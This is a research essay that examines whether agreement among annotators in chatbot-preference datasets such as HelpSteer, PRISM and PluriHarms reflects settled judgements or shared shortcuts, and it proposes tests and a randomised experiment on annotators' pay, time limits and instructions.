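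The choice of answers matters as much as the choice of prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among answers written to reflect different values. People's preferences varied widely within each country, but the answers of the 21 language models in the study did not, and their English answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. When a model generated four answers in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in 15% of cases. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

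Suppose a grieving user writes to a chatbot, and some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith. If both answers in a pair are secular, religious and secular annotators may agree on the kinder one. Their agreement doesn't show that they share values, because they had no chance to disagree about religion. It still isn't artificial consensus as defined earlier, because offering different answers would change the item.

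Similar annotators will also agree more. All of HelpSteer2's annotators lived in the US. In HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa was lowest for the multilingual tasks, whose annotators came from a much wider range of countries, at 0.86 compared with about 0.90 for the other tasks. This is weak evidence that more varied annotators disagree more, because a different vendor also managed the multilingual tasks and the filtering makes small differences in kappa hard to interpret.

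The datasets give mixed evidence about shared shortcuts. A habit of clicking on one side can't explain much of the agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 42% of the time and the first 37%, and the gap may just mean that stronger models appeared second more often. Length doesn't seem to have dominated HelpSteer2 either, since its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.08, down from 0.20 in the original HelpSteer. The low correlation is compatible with length being the most common factor in pairs where annotators disagreed, because some people prefer long answers and others short ones, and their preferences cancel out in an average. However, the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, so it could miss a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

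PRISM dealt with length more directly, by telling every model to answer in 50 words or fewer. This removes most of the incentive to skim, but its effect on agreement is unknown because only one person rated each answer.

Of the working conditions, guidelines have the most visible effect on agreement. NVIDIA told annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference to penalise answers in the wrong language and to consider whether code had enough comments. If two programmers both prefer the commented version, their agreement partly reflects those instructions. Forcing a choice probably mattered too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences, but this may also have led some to use the same shortcut.

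### Why comparing datasets can't separate the causes

The effect of working conditions is hard to isolate by comparing agreement between projects, because the projects also differ in other ways. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref are the best candidates for such a comparison, because Zhang and colleagues calculated an unfiltered kappa for both in the same way. The kappa was 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. But HelpSteer2's annotators came from a managed vendor instead of an open research platform, and they all lived in one country. They scored answers separately instead of comparing them, and saw fewer prompts about dangerous subjects. The two datasets also used answers from different models. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and some may have pushed agreement in opposite directions.

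Even a difference within one dataset can be hard to explain. In three parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, the most common verdicts were that one answer was "better", but in the multilingual part, overall verdicts clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts, taken from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier. Both explanations look incomplete when the previous dataset is also considered.

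| Data | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near zero |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | One answer "better" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One answer "better" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero |

Scale AI's annotators produced both patterns, so the vendor can't be the whole explanation. Both patterns also appear with prompts from ShareGPT. Faults in code may be easier to identify, or the vendor may have changed its training between projects, but four rows are too few to tell.

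More datasets of the same kind wouldn't help much. The seven projects in the earlier tables differ in how they recruited, paid, screened and instructed people, in the answer format, in where the prompts came from, and in where the answers came from. That makes seven possible effects plus a baseline, or eight unknown quantities. Even if every project had published a comparable measure of agreement, there would be only seven figures to estimate them from.

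If NVIDIA and Scale AI kept HelpSteer2's discarded annotations with their dates, they could recalculate kappa after each step, from clarifying the guidelines to removing annotators, and measure how much each contributed to the rise from 0.47 to 0.79.

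## Tests for whether agreement reflects settled judgements

Two annotators who both choose the short necklace answer today agree, but either might choose the long one next week. To find out whether a judgement is settled, a project has to ask the same annotator again, by repeating the item unchanged, rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers. The table shows how often five idealised annotators would make the same choice both times.

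| How the annotator chooses | Repeated unchanged | Question reworded | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a settled preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| By reacting to particular words in the question | 100% | Less than 100% | 100% |
| Always the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The main limit of these tests is that consistency can't rule out a shared shortcut. Annotators who always pick the longer answer, for example, are perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is easier to interpret, because annotators who don't repeat their choices can't have had settled judgements, however well they agreed the first time.

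### Asking the same question later

Researchers rarely measure intra-annotator agreement, which is how often one person gives an item the same label on a second occasion. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Many of these studies repeated items within a single session, so people may have remembered their first answers. In the two studies that compared different intervals between labelling sessions, people became less consistent as the interval grew.

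In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks. They chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
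| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% |

The gap between the columns shows how much people's views differ in a stable way. Suppose each annotator has her own probability, θ, of calling a given text offensive whenever she sees it. With two possible labels,

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of that probability across annotators. If everyone has the same θ, the gap is zero, and apparent differences of opinion are just individuals wavering. If half the annotators always say "offensive" and half never do, the gap is 50 points. In the experiment it was 6 points. People contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the offensive-language items and contradicted someone else on 31.7%, so wavering could account for most of the disagreement. If some people remembered their first answers, the true gap is even smaller.

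There was also no obvious group of careless annotators to remove. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points with 200 items per annotator.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose interpreting labels by checking both whether annotators agree with each other and whether each annotator labels the same item the same way twice. If annotators are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the item is probably subjective. If they are inconsistent and also disagree, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. If they are consistent and agree, the item is straightforward. The experiment failed to validate this scheme, which would also break down if annotators shared a shortcut. If they all chose the longer answer, for example, every item would look straightforward.

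The remaining combination, in which annotators agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, should be rare. It could occur if a vendor changed its guidelines between rounds and everyone changed their answers in the same way.

Preferences between chatbot answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated comparisons after only three days preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Because weak preferences were so unreliable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 "much better" judgements, out of 673 that favoured one answer. This gives cleaner data but leaves out the preferences least likely to be settled.

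### Changing the wording, the order or the reader

A rewording test compares answers to two versions of a question that mean the same thing. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), researchers had 30 new people rate 30 items with the original wording and another 30 rate them with slightly different wording. The items' average ratings had a rank correlation with the original results of 0.98 in the first group and 0.97 in the second, so the new wording evidently changed little. But each person saw only one version, and averages can stay the same while individuals waver, so a stricter test would show both versions to the same people in separate sessions.

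To measure the effect of order, a project needs to repeat some comparisons with the answers swapped and others in the original order. If annotators repeat 70% of their choices in the original order and 60% in the reversed order, position accounts for the 10-point difference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when annotators saw the same pairs again, in reverse order, after a substantial delay. But they were rating how similar two responses were, which should depend less on order than a preference does.

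In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences after they had compared two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that people hold many such preferences weakly. But noticing a swap also takes memory and attention, so someone with a real preference between two unfamiliar texts could miss the swap because she forgot which one she chose.

None of these tests can detect when annotators understand a word differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean accurate and another takes it to mean encouraging, each can still rate answers consistently. They can even agree with each other when an answer is both accurate and encouraging.

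To analyse differential item functioning, psychologists match people from two groups who give similar ratings overall, then look for items that the groups still rate differently. Suppose annotators in two countries rate most answers alike, but those in one country give much lower scores to answers that are correct and blunt. The two groups may understand "helpful" differently, or they may share a definition but disagree about how useful blunt answers are. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone, so they would also need to ask some annotators how they interpreted the question. The method requires many ratings of the same answers from each group, which most preference datasets don't have.

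### Four types of response in PRISM and PluriHarms

A 2026 reanalysis of two existing datasets looked for signs that annotators' ratings weren't genuine preferences. It distinguished four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact results from misreading the task or the scale. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

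PRISM records people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The analysts looked for cases where one person had scored near-identical prompts and answers at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such cases among 683 pairs (20%), but an appendix gives 24,138 among 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM.

In 44 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The analysts read these and assigned each to a type.

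| Type | Cases | One person's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

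These counts can't show how common each type is in PRISM as a whole, because the analysts selected only inconsistent ratings. They also decided the type partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Some of the swings may have come simply from comparison with other replies, since PRISM participants scored up to four answers at a time and could rate a plain greeting high beside worse replies and low beside better ones.

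The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were chosen to include many borderline cases. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so the reanalysis compared each person's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. It treated three pairs as equivalent in meaning, and on these, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly worse, but in 7.9% of comparisons people rated it lower than the other by more than 15 points.

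One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety controls. A gap that large is hard to defend, but a smaller one might be reasonable, since only one of the prompts mentions ignoring alarms. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

The reanalysis also reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the analysts kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

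inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

One test of consistency divides how much an annotator's harm ratings vary within a theme by how much they vary among unrelated prompts. A ratio near 1 means the two vary equally, and a lower ratio means the annotator rates similar prompts more consistently. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the others, so removing the less consistent half makes the prompts look more harmful.

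But this ratio doesn't measure whether an annotator would repeat her judgements. Suppose every theme has equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. One annotator reads carefully and gives 20 to each mild prompt and 80 to each severe one. Her ratio is about 1, so she looks highly inconsistent. Another gives 80 to anything about children and 20 to anything about privacy without reading further, and her ratio is 0. Filtering on the ratio would remove the careful reader and keep the one who judges by topic. If several annotators judged by topic in the same way, filtering would raise agreement. This could happen in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful.

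Filtering could also remove a point of view. If lenient annotators have higher ratios, the remaining labels will be stricter, whether or not those annotators were careless. Screening annotators by demographic or psychological traits wouldn't solve this, because those traits barely predicted the ratio.

The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In the simulation behind it, the analysts repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 labels, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Removing the less consistent annotators therefore changed the labels of 11% of the 150 prompts. The 18.6% may have come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The analysts also don't report how many labels would flip if they removed a random half of the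 annotators, and some would, because so many prompts are borderline. They leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

Their practical advice, which is cheaper and less drastic, is to repeat 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to judge an individual. Someone who would repeat 75% of her choices in the long run could easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. The same data would give a much better estimate for the group.

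### Comparing annotators with themselves instead of an expert

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues use repeated pairs to estimate η, the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully. They assume that she repeats a careful choice with probability 1 − δ/2 and a careless one half the time, so

P(same choice twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If the company compares her with an expert instead, the probability of a match is ½ + ηc/2, where c reflects how strongly annotators and the expert lean the same way. Effort is easier to detect when the number multiplying η is larger, and the number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that number.

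When both annotators and experts split 60–40, c is only 0.04. If careful annotators repeat 99% of their choices, 1 − δ is 0.98, and the company needs about 600 times as many expert checks as repeats. If they repeat only 68%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 1 − δ is 0.36, and the company needs about 80 times as many. On pairs where people split 80–20, c is also 0.36, so at the 68% repeat rate an expert check is as informative as a repeat.

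The advantage depends on people having settled preferences. Suppose a careful annotator has no fixed view of a pair and has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer each time she sees it. She repeats her choice 52% of the time, the same rate at which she matches the expert.

A low repeat rate is also ambiguous. An annotator who repeats 80% of her choices may judge every pair carefully but waver on some (η = 1 and δ = 0.4), or she may read only 60% of the pairs, have firm views on those, and click at random on the rest. A company that docks her pay for a low repeat rate could therefore be penalizing her for honest uncertainty.

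### Discounting matches from a shared source

Matching labels are weak evidence of consensus if they all have the same source, and timestamps can help reveal whether they do. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for 901 tweets that all the annotators labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for 2,148 tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The length of the tweets made almost no difference. The gap may have arisen because annotators working at the same time conferred or copied, or because their standards drifted between days. Project teams that find such a pattern should investigate it before treating the matching labels as independent.

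Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method to deal with annotators who copy a chatbot. It extends correlated agreement, which rewards matches on the same item and subtracts matches across different items. The requester first has an AI model label the items, then makes these comparisons only among items the model labelled the same way.

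For example, take the pairs where the model prefers the left-hand answer. Suppose that on half of these pairs 95% of careful annotators also choose left, and on the other half 45% do. Two careful annotators then match on 70.5% of the pairs. Their choices on two different pairs match 58% of the time. The difference, 0.125, is their score, and it reflects what they noticed beyond the model's verdict. An annotator who copies the model always chooses left, so she matches her peers as often on different pairs as on the same pair, and she scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, whereas ordinary correlated agreement would give them 0.50 if the model chose left half the time.

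Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each group made up between 0% and 20% of the annotators. The table shows the results for a preference dataset with 10,461 comparisons. A score is the probability that a method ranks a real annotator above a simulated cheater, so random ranking would score 0.5.

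| Method | Average score | Score exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Matches that differ from the model's label | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Statistical model of each annotator's errors | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Output agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The advantage was much smaller for labelling comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, where the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94 and ordinary correlated agreement scored between 0.84 and 0.92.

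The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheaters. If the requester doesn't know which model that is, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating scores with several models and using the lowest. They tested five models, all now old. They also warn that the method could reward the wrong matches once AI greatly surpasses people at a task. This is a serious problem when annotators are looking for factual errors, because a careful annotator who finds the same mistake as a good chatbot earns little credit for it.

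A requester could apply the same calculation to length by replacing the model's label with "the longer answer". Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 77.5% of the time on every pair, as when half the judgements follow the length rule. They match 65% of the time both on the same pair and across different pairs, so their score is zero. If instead 90% favour the longer answer on half the pairs and 90% favour the shorter one on the rest, they match 82% of the time on the same pair and 50% across different pairs, for a score of 0.32. The score would measure how much agreement remains after accounting for length, but it would also discount agreement among people who read both answers and prefer more detail.

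### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers would have to vary working conditions to tell whether annotators sincerely prefer an answer or are taking a shortcut that those conditions encourage. No published experiment on judgements of chatbot answers appears to have randomly assigned pay, time limits and instructions while recording each annotator's votes, including repeat votes on the same items.

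Such an experiment could recruit everyone through the same advertisement, so that the conditions don't affect who signs up. It could then assign people at random to one of the eight combinations of these conditions:

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1.25 per comparison | $15 an hour |
| Time | Three minutes per comparison | No limit |
| Instructions | Detailed guidelines | "Choose the answer you prefer" |

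Every annotator would judge the same 24 pairs of answers. In eight pairs, one answer would contain a hidden factual error. The other 16 would be matters of taste, with one answer much longer in eight pairs and both answers similar in length in the other eight. Two weeks later, the annotators would judge 12 of the pairs again. Half would keep their original pay, time limit and task design, and half would switch to the second version of all three. In both groups, the researchers would randomly swap the order of the answers in some pairs. They would keep every vote, including those from annotators who failed checks.

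Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of people choosing the longer answer on a single pair would take about 350 people in each version of a condition. Each person counts towards all three comparisons between versions, so about 700 people would be enough. At five minutes per pair and $15 an hour, their pay would come to about $32,000, far less than the cost of a small commercial contract. The researchers should recruit extra people, since only 16 of the 30 who started Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment finished it. They should also check whether more people drop out under one set of conditions, because the remaining groups might then not be comparable.

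If pay creates artificial agreement, annotators should agree more under the piece rate than under hourly pay on the same pairs. If this happens because they use length as a shortcut, the extra agreement should appear mainly on matters of taste where one answer is much longer. People who switch pay schemes should also change their answers more often than people who stay on the same one. For example, if 90% choose the longer answer under the piece rate and 60% do so under hourly pay, at least 30 in 100 people would have to change their answer when they switched. People who stayed on the piece rate might still repeat 95% of their choices, but that consistency wouldn't show that their judgements were settled.

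The same comparisons would work for deadlines and guidelines. Detailed guidelines would probably raise agreement, and the repeat answers would show whether people still followed the rules after the researchers withdrew them. If agreement were lower under a deadline, hurried people would probably be making mistakes unrelated to one another's.

If agreement didn't change, the annotators might have settled judgements, or they might be using a shortcut even when they had time to read and no reason to hurry. The researchers could test this by padding the shorter answers with irrelevant text until they were longer than the others. This would give annotators who judge by length a reason to switch to the padded answers, but not those who like useful detail.
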